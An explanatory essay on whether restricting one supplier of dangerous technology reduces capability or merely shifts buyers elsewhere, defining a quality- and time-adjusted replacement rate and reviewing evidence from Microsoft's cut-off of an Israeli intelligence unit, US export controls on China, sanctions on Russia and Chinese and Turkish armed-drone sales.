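# Restricting one supplier of dangerous AI capabilities: do buyers switch or go without?

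## What it means to restrict a supplier, and how switching is measured

Restricting a supplier means closing off one source of a technology while other sources stay open. Governments do it by refusing export licences, blacklisting firms, or forbidding their own agencies to buy from a specific company. Companies do it by refusing a customer. The usual aim is to keep some capability, such as mass surveillance or precision bombing, from particular users, and whether this works depends largely on what the refused buyer does next.

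In September 2025 Microsoft cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some of its cloud storage and AI services. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told staff that a review of Microsoft's business records had found evidence for parts of a Guardian report. The Guardian had reported that the Israeli army used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls, gathered through mass surveillance. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) identified the customer as Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, and reported that it also lost AI-powered analysis tools.

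The unit had probably moved the calls by then. The Guardian's sources said that it took them out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the newspaper's first article, about seven weeks before the cut-off. It planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to an extract that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the army confirmed the plan. The army had already uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers in early 2024 to use the company's facial recognition software, according to leaked documents described in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*.

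Public evidence does not settle whether Microsoft's refusal reduced the surveillance. The army had a second supplier, but Israel Hayom expected a move to another cloud to take time, and Azure had offered real-time processing and pattern recognition as well as storage. Every restriction of this kind leaves the same uncertainty about how much of the lost supply buyers replace, how good the replacements are, and how long switching takes.

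### Four ways to close off a supplier

A government can forbid a seller to export. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2007 American rule on China that required exporters of certain dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to get a licence if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were headed for a military use.

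A government can instead restrict the buyer. A procurement ban stops public bodies, and sometimes their contractors, from dealing with a named supplier. The barred agency may still buy from any other supplier, and governments that impose such bans often want this rerouting (meeting the same demand through another seller or channel). They worry that the supplier might spy on them or fail them in a crisis, and don't object to the capability itself.

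Another method is to cut a vendor off from its own inputs. A maker of cameras or spyware may depend on foreign chips, software and servers. Without them, its product gets worse, more expensive or slower to arrive for all its customers, including those in countries that took no part in the decision.

Finally, a seller can withdraw by choice, as Microsoft did. No law then stops a competitor from taking the business, and a buyer who expects the refusal can try to prevent it by contract. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent, unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract* reports that Israel feared Google or Amazon might withdraw service under pressure from employees or shareholders, and that both companies accepted unusual controls in their cloud contract with the government.

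The Entity List, the best-known American blacklist, restricts exports to a firm and so deprives it of American inputs for whatever it sells. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the list. Anyone who wants to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, even if the shipment starts in a third country or the items change hands within the buyer's own country. Many entries cover every item under those rules and others only some, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025). Each entry also has its own policy for reviewing licence applications, most commonly a presumption of denial. In September 2025, for example, a government committee listed the National Time Service Center of the Chinese Academy of Sciences for acquiring American items to support military space work and quantum technology. The licence requirement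 covers all items, according to the Federal Register entry. The committee adds a name by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one.

The list does not forbid anyone to buy from a listed firm. BIS's *Policy Guidance* allows American companies to have other dealings with one, although the agency treats any such transaction as a "red flag". A listed camera maker can therefore keep selling worldwide. The listing hurts those sales directly only if the firm cannot replace its American parts, and indirectly if it scares customers away.

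### Where refused buyers go

A refused buyer can switch to a rival's product. This is quick if a rival exists, but the substitute usually does less than the original. The buyer may also get the original through another channel, such as a smuggler, a reseller in a third country, or a foreign firm that rents out access. The product is then just as good, but the buyer pays more, risks losing the goods, and may get no repairs or updates. Producing a substitute at home is the slowest route and often gives the worst results at first, but foreign governments cannot cut off the supply as easily afterwards.

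Buyers combine these routes. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's blog Liberty Street Economics, reports that Chinese firms under American export controls formed new ties with local suppliers and also bought more from foreign suppliers outside the controls.

The remaining possibility is that the buyer goes without, by shelving the project, running it on a smaller scale, or making old equipment last. Going without is easy to overlook because it leaves no invoice, whereas a deal with a new supplier is reported in the news. For that reason alone, accounts based on press reports probably overstate switching.

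### The replacement rate

The replacement rate puts a number on the mixture:

replacement rate = rise in other sources' supply ÷ fall in the restricted supplier's supply

The raw switching rate is the share of a restricted supplier's lost sales that other sources make up, so a rate of 0% means buyers go without everything they lost. For example, if a restriction cuts a supplier's sales from 100 units a year to 20, and other sources respond by selling 50 more, they have made up 50 of the 80 lost units, a raw rate of 62.5%.

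Counting units ignores quality. If each substitute does 60% of the job, the 50 substitutes are worth 30 originals, and the adjusted rate is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. Buyers' total capability falls from 100 to 50, made up of the 20 originals they can still buy and substitutes worth another 30. So it can be true both that buyers replaced most of the units they lost and that the restriction halved their capability.

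The 60% is a simplification, because a drone with 60% of the range works well against targets within that range but is useless against targets beyond it. Measuring by value distorts the rate in a different way. If the substitutes cost half as much as the originals, the raw rate by value is only 31%, although the same 50 units arrived.

Time matters as much as quality. Suppose other sources add nothing for two years and then 50 units a year. Counting everything since the restriction began gives:

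| Years since the restriction | Raw rate | Adjusted rate | Capability received, against what buyers would have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 40 of 200 |
| 5 | 37.5% | 22.5% | 190 of 500 |
| 10 | 50% | 30% | 440 of 1,000 |

The cumulative rates approach 62.5% and 37.5% but never reach them, because buyers never make up the shortfall from the first two years. For a buyer whose war will be over in eighteen months, the restriction amounted to an 80% cut, and the later recovery doesn't matter. A buyer building up an arsenal over decades cares mainly about the long-run rate. Any reported rate should therefore specify the date it runs to.

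The rate can also exceed 100%. Suppose the refused buyer builds a factory that makes 80 units a year for its own use and another 30 for export to countries the original supplier had always turned away. Other sources have then added 110 units against 80 lost, a raw rate of 137.5%. The world may still have less capability than before. If each new unit is 60% as good as an original, the 110 units are worth 66 originals, and the total falls from 100 to 86. Measured by total capability, the restriction has backfired only if the new product does more than about 73% of the original's job. The argument that American refusals helped China and Turkey become exporters of armed drones is a claim of this sort. China's 2010 cut in rare earth export quotas similarly spurred alternative supply and innovation around the world, according to research by Alfaro and colleagues that Liu and colleagues cite.

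### Relatives in competition and climate economics

Competition economists judge mergers using a close relative of the replacement rate called the diversion ratio, which measures how much of product A's lost business goes to product B when A's price rises. Ten Kate and Niels (2014) show in *The Diversion Story* that people have read the ratio in two ways: as the share of A's departing customers who switch to B, and as B's extra sales divided by A's lost sales. The two differ when customers change how much they buy. If a police force that used to order ten cameras from A now orders four from B, that is a complete switch under the first reading and 40% under the second. The replacement rate uses the second reading but includes the extra sales of all other sources, not just B.

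*Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) shows that the share of departing buyers who purchase nothing depends on what drove them away. In a well-known set of car data, the share who would buy nothing was around 30% lower if their car became unavailable than if its price rose slightly. This is probably because a small price rise drives away the least committed buyers, while removing the product also displaces people who badly want something like it. A total refusal to sell resembles removal, so evidence from price rises would exaggerate how many refused buyers go without.

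A diversion ratio also holds rivals' prices and reactions fixed, because it is meant to measure how closely two existing products substitute for each other. The replacement rate has to include those reactions. Rivals may expand or build something new because a competitor has left, and over several years this can matter more than customers' first choice of substitute.

Climate economists use the same calculation to measure what they call leakage. When a country taxes or caps its emissions, some production moves abroad. Leakage is the resulting rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home, so at 100% the policy has not reduced global emissions. Economists measure it in tonnes of carbon rather than tonnes of steel, so it is higher when production moves to dirtier mills. Adjusting the replacement rate for quality follows the same principle, but it usually lowers the figure because substitutes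 for a restricted technology tend to do less than the original.

### Why before-and-after figures mislead

The numerator and denominator of the fraction both depend on what each side would have sold without the restriction, which nobody can observe. The simplest method is to compare sales before and after the restriction, but it goes wrong in several ways.

Demand may have been growing anyway. Suppose the invented supplier's rivals sold 40 units before the restriction and 90 after it, and the whole market would have grown by a quarter without the restriction. The supplier would then have sold 125 units and the rivals 50. Measured against those figures, the supplier lost 105 units and the rivals gained 40, so the rate is 38%, well below the 62.5% from the raw figures.

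Rivals may also have been improving anyway. If the market was not growing but a rival's new model would have taken 30 of the supplier's sales without the restriction, the restriction accounts for only 50 of the units the supplier lost and 20 of the units rivals gained, a switching rate of 40%. Critics overlook this when they attribute every later advance by a rival to the restriction, as do officials who attribute every sale the supplier lost to it.

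Secret purchases push the error the other way. Counting fifteen smuggled units that no customs office recorded would raise the unadjusted rate from 62.5% to 81%. The adjusted rate would rise proportionally more, from 37.5% to 56%, because smuggled units are the original product and need no quality adjustment.

The choice of starting date can also mislead. Unit 8200 reportedly moved its archive weeks before Microsoft acted, so a comparison that began on the day of the cut-off would miss the move. It is better to compare the restricted buyers with similar buyers whom the rule did not cover, but restrictions can affect those buyers too. Liberty Street Economics found that American suppliers affected by export controls also dropped Chinese customers whom the government had not targeted. Using those customers as the comparison group would make the controls look weaker than they were.

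Liu and colleagues name further obstacles. Controls usually cover a few specialised products, which leaves little to compare them with. Data are scarce for targets such as North Korea and Iran, and progress in military technology is hard to measure because governments hide it.

Even a controlled experiment leaves doubt about how much buyers switch. In *An Experimental Approach to Merger Evaluation*, Conlon and Mortimer (2016) removed top-selling snacks from sixty vending machines in office buildings and watched what people bought instead. Swings in overall demand blurred the results, so to get usable estimates they had to assume, among other things, that removing a snack could not raise total sales. That assumption is safe for snacks, but it fails when an arms restriction creates a new exporter. No government will run such an experiment on missiles, and most estimates of switching rest on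 much weaker evidence.

### The foreign availability test

American export law has its own test of whether buyers can go elsewhere. An exporter can tell BIS that foreign suppliers already sell an item the United States controls for national security reasons. BIS then gathers evidence on four criteria listed in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The item must be available in fact to the country concerned, from a source outside the United States, in sufficient quantity, and at comparable quality.

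Under US export rules, an item is available in fact to a country if the country makes it or can get it from a third country. For countries under national security controls, the quantity is sufficient if it meets their military needs, so that American exports would add nothing significant. Comparable quality covers function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life. The eCFR lists manufacturers' catalogues, trade articles, photographs and eyewitness depositions as examples of evidence.

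If BIS refuses a licence and the Commerce Secretary then finds that foreign availability exists, BIS must grant the licence, but only for the items, countries and quantities in the claim. Officials can also use the foreign availability test to decide whether to lift a control altogether. The president may override the finding and keep the control, but must then actively negotiate with the governments of the foreign sources to cut off that supply. That duty is sensible, because one country's control alone does little to stop a buyer who has another good source.

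The test and the replacement rate can lead to different conclusions. In the invented example, substitutes that do 60% of the job would probably fail on quality, and the control would stand, even though buyers had recovered three-eighths of what they lost. The test also gives only a yes or no about existing supply, with no estimate of the new supply that the control itself might prompt. Parts of the test are also old. BIS last amended the definitions in 1997, and the list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have been NATO members since 2004.

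Officials also weigh foreign supply outside this formal procedure. While drafting the 2007 rule on China, BIS reviewed 77 product categories and dropped 18. Availability from other countries was its third criterion, after military usefulness and the extent of American exports. Liu and colleagues later used the 18 dropped categories as a comparison group for the 59 that stayed under control. This is about as good a natural experiment as the subject offers, but if officials tended to drop goods that China could easily buy elsewhere, the two groups differed from the start in how easily buyers could switch.

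## Dual-use goods: what trade records show after US export controls

Liu and colleagues studied the 59 product groups that the 2007 China Rule controlled and the 18 that BIS dropped from the draft. Other teams have since studied Chinese firms on the Entity List and the export bans on Russia after 2022. Most of this work finds that restricted buyers lost a great deal in the first years and that other foreign sellers made up only part or none of the loss. It is harder to establish how much buyers replaced with domestic supply, because most of the evidence is patents.

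### The China Rule and Chinese imports

Liu and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups changed after the rule. One group was Chinese firms that had imported at least one controlled product before 2007, and the other was firms that had imported a dropped product but no controlled one. If purchases fell by 40 in the first group and by 10 in the second, for example, the method would assume that 10 of the fall would have happened anyway and attribute the other 30 to the rule. The groups can differ at the start, but the method assumes that their purchases would have changed by the same amount without the rule. To make that more plausible, the researchers compared firms in the same county and year, so that local booms and subsidies would affect both groups equally. They also allowed for different trends among firms that had grown fast or patented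 heavily before 2007. Their data combine customs records, company accounts and patent filings for about 10,000 firms between 2000 and 2013.

Imports of controlled goods from the United States fell 89.5% against their earlier mean, and imports of the same goods from the whole world, the United States included, fell 55.4%. Subtracting one percentage from the other does not give the share of the loss that other countries replaced, because the two start from different baselines. Many firms import nothing in a given year, and zero has no logarithm, so the estimates use a similar function that accepts zeros. Converting the results back gives a typical starting value of about 20 for American goods, 1,080 for goods from elsewhere and 1,540 for all sources together. The fall in American goods from 20 to 2 cannot explain why the total fell from 1,540 to 680. These typical values do not add up as dollars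 would, because a firm that stops importing altogether weighs heavily in the average, however little it used to buy. The percentages also depend on whether imports are counted in dollars or in thousands of dollars. They indicate the direction and rough size of the change and should not be read as money lost.

A simpler measure is whether a firm imported any controlled goods in a given year. The chance of importing them from the United States fell by 18 percentage points, from a base of 27%, and the chance of importing them from anywhere fell by 10 points, from a base of 53%. On net, about 8 in every 18 firms that stopped importing them from the United States still imported them from other countries. These firms seem to have relied on sellers they already had, since the share of firms buying from non-American sellers also fell, by 4 points.

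Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison in two other ways. First, they paired each affected firm with a similar unaffected one. Second, they weighted the unaffected firms so that their earlier trend resembled that of the affected firms. This second method required complete records, which left a much smaller sample. The table converts their estimates for the value of imports into percentages.

| Comparison | Chance of buying from non-American sellers | Value bought from non-American sellers | Value bought from all foreign sellers |
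|---|---|---|---|
| Main | −3.8 points | −7% (could be chance) | −55% |
| Paired firms | −10.7 points | −59% | −82% |
| Weighted firms | −2.1 points (could be chance) | +51% (could be chance) | −12% (could be chance) |

No version shows a clear gain for other foreign sellers, and the paired comparison shows a clear loss. The 51% rise is weak evidence because its margin of error runs from a loss of about a fifth to almost a tripling. Non-American sellers may have lost business because the rule also covered American goods re-exported from third countries. They may also have lost sales because a firm that gives up a production line stops buying the rest of the machines for it, whoever makes them.

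The design probably exaggerates the fall in purchases. The affected firms were those that had bought a controlled product before 2007, and the comparison firms had bought none. But a factory that buys a lathe in 2005 may not need another for ten years, so its purchases would have dropped after 2007 even without the rule, while the comparison firms' purchases could only rise from zero. The same effect lowers measured purchases from non-American sellers and may hide a modest gain. It can't fully explain the fall in purchases of American goods, because it applies to goods from every country and purchases of American goods fell far more than the rest. A second comparison, of products instead of firms, largely avoids the problem. It also shows a fall in imports of controlled goods, but with only 77 products the estimates are imprecise.

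These trade records do not cover goods made in China, so if a factory replaced its American lathe with a Chinese one, they would include only the lost import. Company accounts suggest that the harm was mild. Sales fell 3.4% and capital 5.7% relative to the comparison firms, while profits, employment and spending on inputs did not change measurably. Either the firms found Chinese substitutes, or they made old machines last, or the imports had mattered less than their price suggested. Other foreign sellers probably replaced close to none of the lost imports, but trade data do not measure how much Chinese producers replaced.

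Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China*, found that from 2017 to 2021 American exports of controlled products to China held steady or rose relative to exports of the same products to other countries. But their method would have had trouble detecting a fall. To link the control list to trade statistics, they had to translate it into customs codes, which are much broader. Depending on the translation, the matching codes cover between 22% and 40% of American exports to China, whereas only 0.72% of those exports went out under a BIS licence in 2022. The set of controlled codes also barely changed over the period. Their main estimate therefore depends largely on whether China buys more of these goods than other countries do, and much less on how exports changed after a control was imposed.

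The 2007 study has a milder form of the same translation problem, and its "controlled" codes include headphones, ball bearings and portable computers. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, avoids the problem because its export records include the control classification itself. It reports that the 2014 US controls on exports to Russia made US firms less likely to ship the targeted goods there, and that the share of US exports under controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

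### What happens to firms on the Entity List

Firms on the Entity List can still sell their products, so their revenue is a rough test of how well they coped. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 Chinese firms on the list with firms not on it, using 2012–2024 company accounts. On average, listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36% over the following years. The revenue loss grew from 35% after one year to 82% after five, although the five-year figure comes only from firms added to the list before 2020.

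Firms' solvency did not change after listing, and the authors conclude that listing shrinks firms without putting them out of business. But their sample could hardly have shown closures, because it excluded firms that collapsed within two years of listing. Of 1,227 listed Chinese firms, they could match 660 to financial records, and they kept the 149 with enough data, including at least three years of accounts after listing. The evidence therefore shows that the surviving firms were in reasonable financial health, but the share that survived is unknown.

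Lost revenue is also a poor measure of lost capability. Albertson and colleagues offer several explanations for the fall: worse components may have made the products less attractive, customers may have taken the listing as a warning, or the firms may have been unable to fill their orders. If customers left because of the warning, the firm can still make everything it made before. Listed firms may also set up related companies to get around the rule, which the data do not capture. And if an unlisted Chinese rival picked up the customers, China as a whole lost much less than the listed firm did. That rival may also be in the comparison group, where its gains would make the listed firm's losses look larger.

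*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), the research behind the Liberty Street Economics post, points the other way. It followed 92 Chinese organisations on the Entity List and two related lists, using a database of supplier relationships compiled from company filings, press releases and news reports. After listing, these firms lost American suppliers at a higher rate than other Chinese firms did, but they gained enough new Chinese suppliers that their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing non-American suppliers also saw revenue rise, most clearly in countries allied with the United States, which suggests that the listed firms bought more abroad as well. One example is ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, which increased its sales to China until the Dutch government restricted them years later.

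Firms replaced roughly as many suppliers as they lost, yet listed firms in the other study lost more than half their revenue. Both results can be true because a count of suppliers gives the same weight to a company that provides screws as to one that provides the only processor that will run the product. Crosignani and colleagues had no data on the value or quality of what the new suppliers delivered. Their figures for foreign suppliers also cover sales to all customers, so part of the rise may have come from other customers. The two studies also follow different sets of firms. If a single missing component can hold back a whole product, the revenue figures are the better guide to what the firms lost, though frightened customers may account for some of the lost revenue.

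In the three years after the US put a Chinese customer on one of the lists, its American suppliers did not find enough new customers elsewhere to make up for those they had lost in China. Their revenue fell 8.6% and their employment 7.1%. The 156 affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value in the weeks around the announcements.

### Russia after 2022

Goods rerouted through third countries are usually hard to trace, but Russian customs records give both the country that shipped a good and the country that made it. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) used these records to follow goods that 35 governments had banned from export to Russia. The bans covered 36% of Russia's prewar imports by value.

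Russia's direct imports of sanctioned products from the sanctioning countries fell 55% on average, and 72% by the end of 2023. Over the same period, its imports of those products from ten friendly countries, including China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, rose 138%. Almost all of that increase was goods made outside the country that shipped them, and about two-thirds of it came from factories in the sanctioning countries. Russian buyers mostly got the original products through other countries, and few switched to Chinese or Turkish equivalents. Even so, total imports of sanctioned products from all sources fell 27%.

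Egorov and colleagues estimate that rerouting replaced about half of the lost trade. The figure seems to come from comparing a 55% fall with a 27% fall, but here too the percentages have different baselines. The 55% applies only to the flows that a government banned, and the 27% to all imports of a product once any country had banned it. Products that at least one country banned made up more than 80% of Russia's prewar imports, so the banned flows were roughly 45% of the trade in those products. A 55% cut to those flows would reduce the total by about a quarter, which is nearly the whole measured fall. That would leave almost no room for replacement, which is hard to reconcile with the surge through friendly countries. All these estimates are changes relative to comparison groups, so they can't simply be added together. The replacement rate could be well below one half, but these figures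 are not enough to calculate it.

The quality of sanctioned goods may also have fallen. Their price per kilogram did not rise relative to other imports, although roundabout routes normally cost more. That would fit a shift to cheaper or inferior versions.

The shortages affected Russian production. Firms that had imported the banned goods before the war lost about 14% of their revenue compared with other firms, and those in science and technology lost about 18%. Unlike Albertson and colleagues, Egorov and colleagues checked whether competitors gained what these firms lost. Industries that had depended more on banned imports also shrank, so rivals and new firms did not replace the lost sales. The state did not replace them either, since the value of the affected firms' government contracts fell by 31%.

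The sanctions look much less effective for weapons parts. Imports of the components that Russian weapons depend on, as listed by Ukraine's military intelligence service, did not fall and may have risen. Wartime demand had surged, so imports might have risen further without the bans, but Russia kept getting the parts. Firms with military contracts did lose imports and revenue, about as much as other firms did. Most likely, the state reserved its best smuggling routes for a short list of parts and left ordinary factories with shortages. The average replacement rate can therefore be low even when the buyers a restriction is mainly meant to stop still get most of what they want.

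### Patents as evidence of substitutes

The main evidence that controls spur innovation comes from the China Rule. Relative to comparison firms, affected importers raised their research and development spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Applications in fields related to the controlled products rose 65.1%, but from a low base. About 2% of firms filed one in a typical year before 2007, and the rule added 1.1 percentage points. Applications in unrelated fields rose 41.6%, so the firms did more than try to reproduce what they had lost. Private companies drove the increase. The response was narrower among Chinese suppliers of controlled products, whose related patent applications more than quadrupled. Albertson and colleagues list four other recent papers that find more research or patenting after Chinese firms join the Entity List, so the basic finding does not depend on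 one rule or one dataset.

A patent application shows that a firm has claimed an invention. Liu and colleagues tested whether the extra applications were copies of foreign technology by counting only invention patents that the Chinese office later granted, and these rose too. Since 2008 Chinese law has required inventions to be new relative to everything publicly known anywhere in the world. This makes the test a real check, because the main count also includes utility patents, a lesser kind that Chinese examiners in those years did not test for novelty. But examiners judge whether an idea is new, so a new machine tool design can win a patent and still cut less accurately than the American model it is meant to replace.

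The fourfold rise among suppliers amounts to only about 0.07 extra related patent applications per firm each year, or one for every fourteen suppliers. Their research spending and total patenting did not rise measurably. They may have moved existing engineers onto the controlled products, or started to patent work they would previously have kept secret. Either could help China replace imports, but neither looks like a large increase in research.

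The study's method of identifying suppliers may also inflate the result. The tax invoices that show who sold to whom begin in 2014, so the study applies the 2014 network to the whole period from 2000. Suppose an importer lost its American source in 2007, tried several Chinese makers and kept the one that had developed a decent substitute. The 2014 records would list that maker as a supplier but not the ones that failed. Part of the measured rise would then come from importers keeping the suppliers that had proved inventive.

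For importers, the patent results are more robust than the spending results. When Liu and colleagues paired similar firms, the increase in patenting remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the weighted comparison, the rise in related patents remained significant, but the rise in total patents did not. The most reliable finding is therefore a modest increase in patenting close to the controlled technologies.

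Imports of controlled goods dropped in the first year of the China Rule and had not recovered six years later. Listed firms were still shrinking after five years, and Russia's imports of sanctioned goods were still down at the end of 2023. Patenting began to climb soon after the 2007 rule and kept climbing until the data end in 2013, but Liu and colleagues leave open whether it led to lasting technical progress or higher productivity. Together, the studies are evidence of a large early reduction followed by a sustained effort to build substitutes, but they don't show how good the substitutes became.

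Judging that takes evidence of how accurate the products are, how often they fail, and whether customers choose them when the foreign original is also for sale. Chinese AI chips can at least be compared with Nvidia's on the same task. Such comparisons are much harder to find for the lathes, lasers and navigation instruments covered by the 2007 rule, some of which went into military work.

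## Armed drones: American refusals and Chinese and Turkish sales

Armed drones are easier to trace than lathes, which stay inside factories, because people film drones in wars and photograph the wreckage. Researchers can therefore name some of the buyers whom the United States refused and identify what they bought instead. Most of these drones are reusable aircraft that a crew on the ground flies and aims. They are a precedent for how military technology spreads when one seller restricts sales, but they offer little evidence about weapons that pick their own targets.

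### A missile agreement that covered drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal agreement to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States and six other countries founded it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), its strictest class, Category I, includes complete drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members accept "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these drones, armed or unarmed, and approve them only on rare occasions. They have more discretion over Category II, which includes drones that can fly as far with a lighter load. The agreement doesn't cover manned aircraft, so the United States could sell a country fighter jets but would almost always have to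 refuse it a slower Category I drone.

*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a 2020 Foreign Affairs article by the political scientists Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, traces this oddity to the drones of 1987, which mostly flew one-way missions to test missile accuracy or made very short surveillance flights. The Predator and Reaper, which the United States later armed, stay up for many hours and return to base, but they still crossed the Category I threshold. The United States kept to the rules it had helped write and supplied its Category I drones to fellow members such as Britain, France, Germany and Italy. A 2015 US policy also required buyers to respect international law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people.

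China never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime. It promised in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines and maintains that the drones it exports fall just short of Category I, although the Congressional Research Service cites press and expert reports of Category I sales. China also places fewer restrictions on how buyers use the weapons.

### Two refused buyers

The United Arab Emirates wanted armed drones from the United States, but the Predators it bought in 2013 could not carry weapons because the maker had modified the export version, according to Madhavan's *The Sky's the Limit*. The Emirates also bought armed Wing Loong drones, which resemble the Predator, from China, and soon afterwards the Wing Loong II, which carries more weapons. Madhavan presents the Chinese purchase as a response to the unarmed Predators. But China was negotiating with the Emirates by 2011, according to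 ThePrint's *China has become a major exporter of armed drones*, so the Emirates was already considering a second supplier before the American sale.

The United States also refused requests for armed drones from Jordan, Iraq and Saudi Arabia, and Horowitz and colleagues report that all three then bought from China. Madhavan's figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which keeps a public database of arms deals. By those figures, Jordan ordered about 6 drones from China and the Emirates ordered about 50. Every refused buyer on this list found another seller, but this does not show that the replacement rate was 100%. Nobody has published how many American drones these governments would have bought, and a refused government that then bought nothing would have no reason to appear on such a list.

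The quality of the substitutes is also uncertain. Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, described allies who chose Russian or Chinese weapons for quick delivery while expecting that they "might fail 80 to 90 percent of the time", according to Breaking Defense's *China’s Eating Up US Drone Market; U.S. Troops At Risk*. Lord was arguing for faster American sales, and the figure sounds more rhetorical than measured. The buyers' later behaviour is better evidence. Saudi Arabia ordered about 85 Chinese armed drones and in 2025 still asked the United States for more than 100 Reapers. The Emirates reportedly planned in 2022 to buy 120 Turkish drones, and both governments seem to regard the Turkish models as more effective than the Chinese ones, according to Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports*.

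The Chinese drones suited their owners better in one respect, because a buyer of American weapons may not pass them on without Washington's consent. The Emirates provided Wing Loongs to the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a warlord in Libya's civil war, despite a UN arms embargo, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica.

### Who acquired armed drones after 2011

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, built a dataset covering 1994 to 2019 to test what predicts whether a country pursues armed drones and whether it acquires them. The factors they tested included security threats such as terrorism, a government's wish for international status, and whether the country is a democracy. Up to 2010, regime type made no statistically significant difference. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were more than four times as likely as democracies to pursue armed drones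 and more than eight times as likely to acquire them.

Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Eighteen more countries got them by the end of 2019. Eleven of those bought from China, and nine of the eleven were non-democracies in the year they first did so. The United States exported armed drones only to France in that period. Horowitz and colleagues attribute the change to China's entry into the market, which made drones much easier to get for non-democracies than for democracies. Non-democracies' lead over democracies was larger in acquiring drones than in pursuing them, which fits that explanation. If non-democracies had merely wanted drones more, the two leads would probably have been about the same size.

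The finding for the earlier period is weaker. There were so few owners before 2011, all of them democracies, that a test could hardly have detected an effect of regime type on acquisition even if one existed. Uprisings and civil wars also began in the Middle East in 2011, and they may have increased governments' demand for armed drones there. The study estimates the effect of Chinese supply, not of American refusal. Estimating the effect of refusal would require knowing how many of the eleven would have bought American drones if Washington had offered them.

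The same counts also suggest that refusals limited the spread of armed drones for a long time. The United States was firing missiles from drones by the early 2000s, but hardly any other country obtained a drone that could do this for about a decade. Israel, the other early producer, officially restricts sales of armed drones. Until a third seller appeared, a buyer that was refused had little choice but to build its own or go without.

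### Türkiye overtakes China

China later lost its lead to Türkiye. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks transfers of military drones from 1995 to September 2023. From 2018 on, China, Türkiye and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Türkiye made 65% of them (about 45), China 26% (about 18) and the United States 8% (about 6). These shares leave out other sellers, such as Iran, and count each sale once, whether it covers six drones or 120.

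CNAS also reports that drone transfers to Africa rose from roughly two a year before 2020 to nearly 13 a year afterwards. Its own counts imply a steeper rise, from about 1.3 a year (33 transfers in the 25 years to 2019) to about 14 a year (51 in the following 44 months). The counts include unarmed drones, but many of the recent transfers were of the Bayraktar TB2, an armed drone from the Turkish company Baykar. According to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation*, 48 states flew armed drones of the same broad class as the TB2 and the Reaper by March 2025, and 23 of them had acquired their first from Türkiye.

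American restraint plausibly explains China's early drone sales in the Gulf, but it explains the later surge poorly. Chinese sales peaked in 2014, and Türkiye had overtaken China by 2021. American sales were rare throughout, so restraint cannot explain why the market boomed or why Türkiye displaced China. CNAS holds that American adherence to the MTCR gave rise to the competition from both countries, and The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021) gives American restraint as the "one simple reason" for China's success.

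The TB2 sells partly because it costs around $5 million, compared with an estimated $20 million for a Reaper. Many of the governments that bought TB2s would probably never have ordered Reapers, whatever US policy was. Their purchases are new demand, so they should not count toward a replacement rate.

Publicity explains more of the TB2's sales. In 2020 TB2s flew in combat in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory that Azerbaijan and Armenia disputed, and in 2022 videos showed them hitting Russian tanks in Ukraine. All six countries that acquired their first military drones that year got TB2s. By September 2022 the manufacturer, Baykar, could build more than 200 a year. China had delivered 220 drones in a decade, according to the SIPRI count in the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*.

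The idea that a refusal can create a new exporter fits Türkiye better than China. The United States and European countries limited arms sales to Türkiye after it sent troops into Cyprus in 1974, and further sanctions followed. The Turkish company Baykar began developing drones in 2000, and in 2004 the state procurement agency opened large tenders to private firms, partly in response to the sanctions. The United States later declined to sell Türkiye armed drones. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, told ProPublica that Washington worried about human rights violations in the conflict with Kurdish insurgents. Baykar's TB2 entered Turkish service in 2014, and Türkiye used it against those insurgents anyway. Turkish authorities reported strikes that "rendered ineffective" more than 400 people in the south-east between 2016 and 2019.

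Türkiye thus replaced what it had lost and then supplied dozens of other countries, which would put the replacement rate above 100% if the American refusal had caused the whole drone programme. But the programme began before the United States had armed drones to sell, so the refusal at most accelerated it, and nobody has measured by how much.

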